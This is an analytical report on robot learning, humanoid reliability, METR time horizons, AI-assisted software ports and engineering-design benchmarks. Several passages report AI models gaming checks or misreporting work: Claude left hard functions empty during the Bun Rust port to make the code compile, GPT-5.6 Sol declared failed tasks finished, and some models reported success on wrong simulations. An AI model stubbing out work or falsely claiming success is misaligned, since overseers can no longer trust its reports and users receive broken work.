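Teleoperation produces data that match the robot's body exactly, because the robot makes the movements. But it requires a robot and a person for every hour recorded. The person usually can't feel what the robot touches, so the movements are slow and clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Handheld grippers and wearable devices let people collect training data without a robot. *GEN-1*'s pretraining used no robot data, and its developer then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the devices as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images. People wearing them can work at close to normal speed in ordinary workplaces. But pincers can't record some of what a hand does, such as turning a nut with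 two fingers while the others steady the bolt.

Existing video would be an even cheaper source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cooking, folding or repairing things. But he doesn't expect anyone to work out how to recover precise three-dimensional movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future. Some researchers avoid this problem by having a model infer what action occurred between two frames. Li's blog post *Robotics has a scaling law* describes a model called LAPA that learned this way. It did better with instructions and unfamiliar objects than a model trained on real robot actions, but it failed more often at grasping, so video seems to teach a robot what to reach for much better than how to hold it.

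A robot can practise millions of times in a simulator without breaking anything, and this already works well for walking and flying. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and trial and error in simulation afterwards. To train robots to handle objects, a simulator has to model friction and tiny deformations accurately. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

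Developers can also generate training video with AI. According to Li, a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours through a method called DreamGen, which generated many variations from one teleoperated demonstration of picking up and placing an object. Generating video takes chips instead of people's time, so it could use some of the unused compute. But a generated hand can look perfect while gripping a mug in a way that would drop it. If researchers fix this problem, robot developers will have a reason to use as much compute as they can get, and compute could become the bottleneck.

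Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data in four years. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. He argues that conventional engineering, with separate and testable programs for planning and control, can make robots reliable enough to sell now, after which their data can teach them related skills. As an Ambi co-founder he has an interest in this view, but the arithmetic supports it, since ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in a decade. However, working robots mostly record jobs they can already do, so a parcel sorter can learn to stack parcels but won't collect any data on leaking pumps.

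### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data, so collecting more won't help. He starts with the successes in speech, vision and language that inspired these companies. Speech-to-text systems learn from sound that has first been cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone research that preserve what a listener needs. Image classifiers inherited their structure from studies of the visual system in cats and monkeys, and language models learn from writing, which people invented to store language. In each case, people already knew how to record the signal so that another person could understand it later.

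Nobody has a comparable technology for recording and replaying touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on video of people working, which does not record touch.

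Brooks concludes that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He considers it fantasy to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply "within decades". Scientific American reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the same problem "a few-years-away problem" six months earlier. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

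The match experiment supports Brooks less than it seems to. The woman still lit the match, even though she had learned the skill with working fingertips and had no time to practise without them. When a reader asked whether slow robots could still be useful, Brooks replied that he was arguing about whether robots can learn the tasks at all. The experiment mainly showed a loss of speed, so it is weak evidence on that question.

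Brooks's history also contains a counterexample. He acknowledges that researchers expected a machine to need experience of the world to master language, but language models became fluent without it. Similarly, a robot might be able to use cameras to infer much of what a person feels by touch, for example by watching a sponge flatten or a cable go taut.

Some recent results point that way. After pretraining on video alone, Dyna's model needed just 13 minutes of further data to twist open a bottle cap with a pair of five-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence's camera-guided robots have lit matches. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had estimated that robots trained from demonstrations were accurate to only one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold towels. Generalist AI's robots now pack phones into cases, which needs more accuracy. Brooks would answer that videos have long shown robot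 hands performing single tasks, but that the hands couldn't then do other tasks.

Brooks's strongest point is about work people do without being able to see their hands. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that without touch nobody can reach into a bag, recognise several objects and pull out the right one. Electricians and plumbers do this constantly, behind walls and under sinks. Cameras in the fingers might help, and Brooks says he objects only to relying on ordinary cameras. But a robot that has to tell a cross-threaded nut from a tight one will probably need to measure force.

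If Brooks is right about such work, much of the existing data will be of limited use for it, and developers will have to record it again with touch sensors. Recording half a million hours at 10,000 hours a week would take about a year, but building the sensors will take longer. Brooks thinks no laboratory has yet built touch sensing good enough, though he praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The user wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away, and controls the robot hand's fingers while its touch sensors record contact. Brooks also doubts that robots learn the right thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas most robot models map sensor readings directly to movements. He expects years of research, then years of laboratory demonstrations and more years before deployment. Those stages could plausibly take ten years,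 but he doesn't give durations that would add up to several decades.

### The record of his dated predictions

Unlike most forecasters, Brooks dates his predictions. He published a long list of them on 1 January 2018 and has issued scorecards since. The predictions are harder to score than they look because the terms have changed meaning. Brooks says that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that took passengers where they asked without further human control. Companies now use the term for cars that remote operators sometimes assist. Waymo runs such taxis in several American cities, so a sceptical prediction about self-driving cars could be right under the old meaning and wrong under the new one.

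The humanoid forecast has the same problem. Brooks expects that within fifteen years companies will sell many robots with wheels, grippers or three arms and call them all humanoids. If a wheeled robot with two grippers is profitably packing boxes in 2030, he and its maker could disagree about whether it is the kind of robot he meant, and so about whether he was wrong. Brooks himself uses the word "humanoids" for Baxter and Sawyer, the factory robots his former company sold by the thousand. He could therefore be right to be cautious about today's two-legged designs even if the automation of physical work isn't delayed much.

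### Whether general models could overtake robot models

All these forecasts assume that robots will improve mainly by learning from more recordings. ameliakmichael, a Substack writer, argues that frontier models could bypass the need for those recordings. Progress in language models currently does little for robots. π0 and Helix use small, freely available models to understand images and instructions, and better ones wouldn't improve their grip. But a sufficiently capable frontier model might make a robot's decisions and leave the fast movements to smaller models. It might also write much more accurate simulators, or work out the missing movements and forces in existing video. Forecasts based on robot scaling laws would then give dates that are too late, perhaps by a lot.

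The most promising idea is to have a model write the simulator. GPT-6 Astra wrote simple simulators of this kind for the ARC games. A model that could write one for a gripper and a rubber hose would need a few measurements from a real robot instead of thousands of hours of demonstrations. But friction is much harder to simulate than the rules of a game because it changes with dust, wear and moisture.

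ameliakmichael is careful to call this a possibility. Coding agents have transformed programming without yet dramatically speeding up robotics, which may mean that there is no substitute for data from the real world. PaLM-SayCan is a further reason for caution. In 2022 it already had one of the largest language models in the world choosing what the robot should do, but the robot could still perform only the movements it had learned.

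## What robots can do outside demonstrations

A video of a robot lighting a match shows that it has done so once. An employer would also want to know how often the robot fails, how long it takes, what it costs and whether it can cope with a different box of matches. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gathers the evidence on these questions for 14 tasks. It includes only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat scripted movements.

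They call the four measures reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and use them to assign each task to one of five stages. In the "early research" stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings. "Pilot deployment" is real use in a small area or a narrow role. "Production deployment" is commercial use that has proved its economic value and meets the safety and quality standards of its field.

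| Task | Stage, February 2026 | Reliability | Speed | Transfer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of object types |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 75% to 99.4%, depending on the item | From 60% of human speed to under a tenth | New homes and new items |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | 95% | A quarter of human speed | None |
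| Inserting keys, earphones or laces | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unknown | A third to a fifth of human speed | None |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Nobody has tried the full task | Unknown | None |
| Assembling unfamiliar furniture | Early research | Nobody has tried the full task | Unknown | None |

Roboticists interviewed about warehouse picking put its reliability above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles both books and bags of sweets, but it works in a zone without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, apparently unloads heavy boxes faster than people do, but an employee must first bring it to the right container.

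Package sorting looks similar, but robots are less advanced at it. Figure released an uncut hour-long video of one of its humanoids sorting packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Rivière and Denain argue that robots can make up for low speed by working 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, though, a 20-hour day equals five hours of human work, so replacing one eight-hour shift would take 1.6 robots. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the washing.

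For laundry, reliability depends on how much the items vary. A Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder items such as jeans. Price is also an obstacle in homes. At $175 a visit, a weekly cleaner costs as much as a $20,000 robot after about two years, but would take 14 years to cost $130,000, the price Rivière and Denain give for Figure's humanoid.

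Robots can already insert cables when the socket is easy to reach. One laboratory robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, which is more impressive because flexible cables twist and sag. A robot plugging in cables inside a PC case would also have to fit its hand into a small space and work without a clear view, as electricians often do.

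Furniture assembly was much further behind. The best example was a Berkeley robot that held one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank needed specially made handles.

Existing construction robots mostly do single steps such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying, and Rivière and Denain don't assign the industry a stage. A building site changes every day, while a warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot. Lack of demand can't explain the slow progress, since the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers. Of the industries Rivière and Denain discuss, construction best supports the view that physical automation will take decades.

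### Why 95% is often not enough

Many physical jobs fail if any step fails. If a job has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ, provided that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A 20-step repair therefore succeeds about 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

Recovery from errors changes these numbers a great deal. Suppose the robot notices a share d of its failures, undoes the damage and tries once more. Each step then succeeds with probability

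p + (1 − p) × d × p.

| Success per attempt | 20 steps, no recovery | Robot catches half its failures | Robot catches all its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps, notices every failure and tries again does better on the whole job than one that succeeds at 99% and notices no failures. This comparison is optimistic because it assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that failures do no lasting damage. If a bolt has rusted solid, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first, and a robot that cracks a pipe can't undo the crack by trying again.

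The robot also has to notice when something has gone wrong. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches the robot's video and checks that a task is done, such as tightening a light bulb, before the robot starts the next one. Anthropic tested whether general AI models can supervise a robot model and reject bad movements. Newer general models were better at recognising movements that would fail, but on average the supervised robot still did worse than the robot model on its own. A supervisor that keeps interrupting good movements can do more harm than the errors it prevents. However, the best supervisors helped on tasks that the robot model couldn't do alone.

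People can also correct a robot's mistakes. If a robot picks 300 items an hour at 99% reliability, it needs help three times an hour. If each call takes a minute, one person can look after about 20 robots, but only four at 95% reliability. Warehouses can therefore save most of the labour long before robots stop making mistakes. This works less well when the helper has to drive to the site, such as a flooded basement.

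### Tasks that the company did not choose

Robot companies usually choose the tasks they report on. The "Robot Olympics" is a partial exception, because the roboticist Benjie Holson set its tasks. They have bronze, silver and gold levels in five categories, and he meant them to be too hard for the robots of 2025.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company adapted its π0.6 model to the Robot Olympics tasks within months, using less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. Its robots did the gold-level task in three of the five categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Across all the tasks, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through on average. If a task has ten equally hard steps, a 52% success rate overall corresponds to about 94% per step, so a robot that fails half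 the time may still be fairly good at each step.

For comparison, Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the broad robot training that π0.6 had received. This model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way through them. A few hours of practice were evidently enough only because π0.6 had already learned from many other robot tasks.

Holson expected some of the tasks to require force sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" robots with only cameras and simple grippers, which turned a key and spread peanut butter after enough demonstrations. Their success weakens Brooks's argument about touch, at least for work the robot can see. But Rivière and Denain point out that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had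 learned those particular locks.

### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a whole humanoid, including hands with 22 separately controllable movements. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these success rates from the company's own charts.

| Task | Robot's hand | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
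| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Putting together sets of tools | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| Picking objects up from the floor | Five fingers | 45.7% |
| Tying a trash bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |

The insertion result is encouraging for cable work, but the light-bulb results are less encouraging for furniture, because assembling a wardrobe means starting dozens of screws. DeepMind had also specifically trained the model on every task in its demonstration video, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

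A smaller version runs on the robot's own computer. Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, writes that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports that with more hours of data per task, success after adaptation rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a Dexmate robot. A robot that fails between a quarter and half of the time isn't ready for paid work, but the previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The card also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses.

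### Robots in factories and laundries

The successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. DeepMind reports a 96% success rate and says the robot corrected gaps in the trays by itself.

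This is a better test than a laboratory demonstration, but how good 96% is depends on whether DeepMind counted trays or brackets. If 96% of trays were right, a person would have to fix one in 25. If 96% of brackets were right and a tray holds 20, only 44% of trays would be free of mistakes.

РБК-Украина's *Роботы осваивают человеческую моторику* notes that people make almost no mistakes in such repetitive work. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, and Parada says developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks.

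Raising reliability from 96% to 99.9% means cutting errors 40-fold. If more varied recordings reduced errors at the rates Lin and colleagues measured, that would take 80 to 4,000 times as much variety. Developers who doubled the variety every year would need about 6 to 12 years. This estimate is very rough because the rates come from other robots and tasks, and better recovery or practice by trial and error could shorten that time considerably. Still, the need for reliability alone could add a decade to a forecast.

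Recent progress has been faster than that. DeepMind says version 2.5 succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. But even a 100% improvement would have raised the success rate for screwing in a bulb only from 36% to 72%.

Physical Intelligence has also tried its models in ordinary businesses. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot using π0.6 worked at a laundry without human control 92% of the time, while another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At 92% autonomy, a person has to control the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. On Physical Intelligence's website, a business partner praises the model partly because it causes "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

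Human help is also common in cleaning. Loki Robotics' robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, with people steering them remotely in many unusual situations. Most humanoids at work have much narrower jobs. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* cites Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries warehouse totes. Such a robot can be profitable without being much of a step toward one that can do whatever task comes up on a building site.

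### How well skills transfer

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck, and warn against assuming it unless a company has tested it. The few measurements show that transfer depends on what changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model scored 0.83 for progress on familiar tasks, where 1 is a completed task. It scored 0.81 in surroundings that looked different, 0.76 with new kinds of instruction, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements.

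That is a problem for general physical work, because a plumber's jobs differ in more than appearance. The next pipe may be stiffer, or too close to the wall for the usual turn of the wrench.

More varied training data can help. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded 94% of the time when told to move unfamiliar objects. Without web data, success fell to 74%, and leaving out either of two collections of data from other robots reduced it to 49% or 31%. But moving a named object is one of the simplest things a robot can do, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a stuck valve.

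The company makes a bolder claim about its later model, π0.7. According to OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, the model can direct robots to perform tasks they were not explicitly trained for, which surprised the company's own researchers. If outsiders confirm that this works reliably for a wide range of tasks, it will matter more for timelines than a further gain of a few percentage points on towel tasks.

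### The shortage of outside measurement

Almost all of these numbers come from companies that sell robots or robot models. Even the warehouse figure comes from interviews with people in the field. Outside evaluations are rare because they require either a good simulator or a real robot and someone to reset the task after every attempt, for example by putting dishes back in the sink.

RoboArena is a community service that tries to make testing robot models affordable. Volunteers compare models in pairs, and the results are used to give each model a rating like a chess player's (*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*). Such a rating can identify the better of two models, but a factory owner can't learn from it whether either works 99% of the time. The rankings may also be unreliable. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes volunteer teams that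 often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which could bias the results if they dropped the ones going badly.

Robots' results can look much worse in broader tests than in company demonstrations. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48% of the time at the Olympics, but they attempted different tasks, and the company had trained them for each one. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a robot would fail in an average kitchen.

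### Hardware, data or algorithms

To test whether hardware causes a failure, a person can steer the same robot using only its cameras and sensors. If the person can do the job reliably, the hardware is good enough. Physical Intelligence trains its robots on hundreds of such demonstrations per task, so the hardware must be adequate for the tasks they learned, at least at the operator's speed. Two of the Olympic tasks did fail because of hardware, so those failures aren't evidence about learning. The robot's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool.

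Missing data best explains the failures that become less common when developers add recordings. The drop from 94% to 31% in the π0.5 experiment is the clearest case, because the company changed the training data and kept the task the same. The Olympic comparison also supports this explanation, as does a Toyota Research Institute study cited by Rivière and Denain. In that study, a broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts.

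Adjusting after a mistake is the ability most likely to require a new algorithm. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Rao says that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two errors. A robot that repeats the same mistake after hours of practice probably needs more than extra practice. But Generalist AI achieved a limited form of learning from one demonstration by using more data, so even for this ability, the evidence that a new algorithm is needed is only moderate.

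The causes of the light bulb failures are hard to separate. The robot hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time, so it could grip and turn one, but it screwed one in only 36% of the time. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the threads and notice when they bind. It may lack a good enough sense of touch, enough recordings of badly aligned bulbs, or a way to correct the alignment after the first wrong turn. Having a person control the same hand could rule out the first explanation, and training on ten times as many recordings would test the second. If the person succeeded and the extra recordings didn't help, the case for a new algorithm would be much stronger.

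Furniture assembly and construction are harder to judge, because robots have attempted so little of the work that there are few failures to study. Developers haven't tested whether a robot can learn these skills from hundreds of thousands of hours of varied building work, so the absence of robot builders is weak evidence that the skills require a new algorithm.

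## Automating engineering design and testing

Engineers do much of their work on computers, so AI could automate a large part of engineering before robots can do skilled manual work. Engineers usually set requirements, design the product, simulate its behavior, build a prototype, test it, and get a regulator or customer to certify it. The last three steps involve physical objects, which may limit progress however capable the AI is.

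### A stent from requirements to certification

A stent is a small metal tube, cut into rings of zigzag struts, that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A doctor inflates a balloon inside it, which bends the struts outwards. The metal stretches most at the bends, so damage starts there. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent to reduce this strain, using at most 15 simulations.

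People required the new stent to open as wide as the old one, shorten no more and use no more metal. They also set up the simulation and wrote the software that describes the stent's shape as about 1,650 adjustable values. Astra then worked without human help for 35 hours, writing each design, reading the strain at every bend and deciding what to change. Its best design lowered the 90th-percentile strain across the 60 bends by 32%. The model calls cost $19. Tosca, a commercial program for optimising shapes, lowered the strain by 10% with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving.

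About three-quarters of Astra's gain came from its first three designs, which it based on general knowledge and the original stent's results. Its later designs relied more on the simulations. When the researchers secretly shuffled the results among the bends, Astra predicted the highest strain where the shuffled results showed it.

All of these results come from simulations. The table shows what each stage requires if someone wants to sell the stent.

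| Stage | Who does the work | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | People | Agreeing on goals and limits |
| Design | AI alone, using a description of the shape that people wrote | Waiting for simulations |
| Simulation | Software, after a person sets it up | About 2 hours a run, or 17 to 39 in a fuller model |
| Prototype | People and machine tools | Making the part |
| Testing | Laboratory staff, with AI helping to plan and analyse | Physical tests lasting up to months |
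| Certification | A regulator, with AI helping to prepare documents | Trials in patients, which can take years |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the engineering tests it expects for stents. A computer can do the stress analysis and much of the fatigue analysis, but tests of corrosion, strength, durability and particle shedding need physical stents.

### Software engineering, the fastest case

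METR measures AI progress on software with a "time horizon". Its staff pay skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

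*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The horizon therefore rose at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos in about three years, doubling every four to five months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so these measurements can't show how much further newer models have advanced.

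A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, so it can't necessarily replace an engineer for two days. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR compares them to work for a new hire who doesn't know the project. Models do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the result as a whole. Engineers also often need 99% reliability. Mythos's horizon for 80% success was about three hours, and extending the same curve gives only about four minutes for 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks.

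Despite these limits, people have used models for much larger projects. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that rewrites by hand often overrun, and that one estimated at nine months can take more than two years.

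Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies fixed in batches. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until all the tests passed on six platforms.

He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude before it started, then watched its work for recurring problems. At one point Claude got code to compile by leaving the difficult functions empty, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop it. The finished version fixed 128 older bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), which the team has fixed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of the new version in his copy of Claude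 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is in real use.

Most of the Bun port consisted of pieces well within Mythos's horizon, so it doesn't prove that models can do a single task three engineer-years long. Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, and Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so the estimate comes to about four hours per file. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Some of the work, such as reorganising the code so that it could compile in parts, was harder to split up. In other engineering too, one person can get a great deal of work from such models if the job divides into pieces that a computer can check.

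### Why software came first

AI developers had an enormous public archive of code to train models on, including corrections and discussions of bugs. Manufacturers usually keep their drawings and test reports private, and public tutorials mostly cover the simpler parts of mechanical design, so the training data includes few complete examples of somebody planning how to machine a part or finding out why a prototype failed.

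Trials also take much less time, labor and equipment in software development than in physical engineering, which helps both when developers train a model and when people use it. Astra got only 15 simulations of its stent in 35 hours, and a physical trial may need a new part, a technician and a free test bench.

The third advantage is automatic checking. Bun's tests were written in a different language from the program, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Some errors still got through. For example, one feature worked for developers but broke for users because the Rust compiler removed a line from the users' version only. Physical engineers face the same problem more often, because a simulation or test bench never reproduces every condition of use.

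The stent project also had an automatic check, which is a large part of why Astra could work alone. AI should therefore progress fastest in the areas of physical engineering where a computer can score the design. In chip design, for example, engineers describe the logic in code and check most of it by simulation, because making a chip takes months and correcting a mistake can cost millions of dollars.

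METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines how well the trend holds in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, although with weaker data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for mechanical design were a thousand times shorter than for software but grew just as fast, it would reach today's software horizon after ten doublings, or about four years at the recent pace and six at the older one. A delay of decades would require much slower growth, which could happen if trials stay expensive.

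### How well models use engineering software

Most evidence on mechanical design comes from tests of whether models can operate engineers' usual programs. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free program for computer-aided design (CAD). The agents saw only the screen and had to use the mouse and keyboard. The best one, based on GPT-5.4, succeeded on 17.5% of tasks, while a human expert succeeded on 87%. No agent completed any task in machining, stress simulation or technical drawing.

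The researchers checked the saved file rather than the picture on the screen, because a part that looks right is still useless if another engineer can't reopen the file, change a dimension and have the rest of the part adjust. On 50 of the tasks, Dong and colleagues let models write commands instead of using the mouse, and the best score was 16%. With commands, the most common failure was a file with the wrong internal structure, which an engineer couldn't easily edit.

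These results understate what current models can do, because GPT-5.4 was several versions behind Astra by late 2026. Working with a mouse is also a poor way for a model to use a computer, although many engineering programs offer no good alternative. The 87% comes from a single expert who did each task once, and the test included only three stress-simulation tasks and two drawing tasks.

In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and 26 programs, covering mechanical parts, buildings, circuit boards, simulation, machining and 3D graphics. They wrote 1,301 tasks and tested seven models on 306 of them. Claude Opus 5 did best with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. All seven scored zero on 129 tasks.

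The next table shows where the models had trouble. The last column compares each type of task with single-program tasks for the same model, software and way of operating it, because the drawing tasks happened to use programs that the models handle well.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5's score | Share of single-program score kept, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Work in one given program | 50.3 | 100% |
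| Build a model from drawings | 66.7 | 68% |
| Optimise a design | 32.8 | 64% |
| Choose the right program | 25.0 | 30% |
| Pass work through several programs | 8.3 | 11% |

AI agents succeeded in only 6 of 168 attempts to pass work through several programs. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, a table had the wrong column name. People make such mistakes too, but they usually notice when a part becomes 25 times too large.

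However, much of this difficulty comes from the prescribed workflow. Gao and colleagues retested the models on four of these tasks without specifying which programs to use or in what order. All 28 attempts had failed under the original rules, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the models could choose their own method. A company that designs its workflow around AI could therefore automate more than the low score suggests, provided its customers and suppliers don't insist on particular programs.

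False confidence is harder to work around. GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the work finished in 87% of its failures. One agent gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, but its final report stated that the design met every requirement. An engineer who has to check everything the AI produces saves much less time, especially when checking requires as much skill as designing. Design optimisation calls for similar caution, since 169 of 231 attempts scored zero and only nine earned full marks.

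Two broader tests from 2025 also suggest that complete projects are much harder than single pieces of work. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineers. At launch, expert graders judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases across all occupations. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, including product design and architecture, and the best AI agent initially completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Developers have since replaced the models tested several times, so the scores are useful mainly for the contrast between them.

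Neither CADWorld nor EngiWorld included GPT-6 Astra, which may do much better, as it did on the ARC games. The stent project shows that Astra can do useful design work when people give it a suitable way to describe the part, but someone still has to write a new description for every new kind of part. Dong and colleagues also point out that real customers often don't know exactly what they want, while every benchmark task has a stated goal.

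Setting up a simulation may be easier to automate. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 50 objects in ten categories, each from an instruction. But when Starostina and colleagues asked six models to set up a simple study of a bar, the weakest of them accepted simulations that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. People will need to supervise this stage until models reliably notice such errors.

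### What physical testing limits

Suppose AI could do all the work on the screen. The project would still take

time = n × (d/s + p) + c,

where n is the number of prototypes built one after another, d is the time people take to design each one, s is how many times faster AI does it, p is the time to build and test each prototype, and c is the time for certification. The table uses made-up but plausible values for a mechanical product: five prototypes, four weeks to design each, eight weeks to build and test it, and 26 weeks for certification.

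| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 86 weeks |
| AI designs ten times faster | 68 weeks |
| AI designs instantly | 66 weeks |
| AI designs ten times faster, and two prototypes are enough | 43 weeks |
| As above, and building and testing take half as long | 35 weeks |

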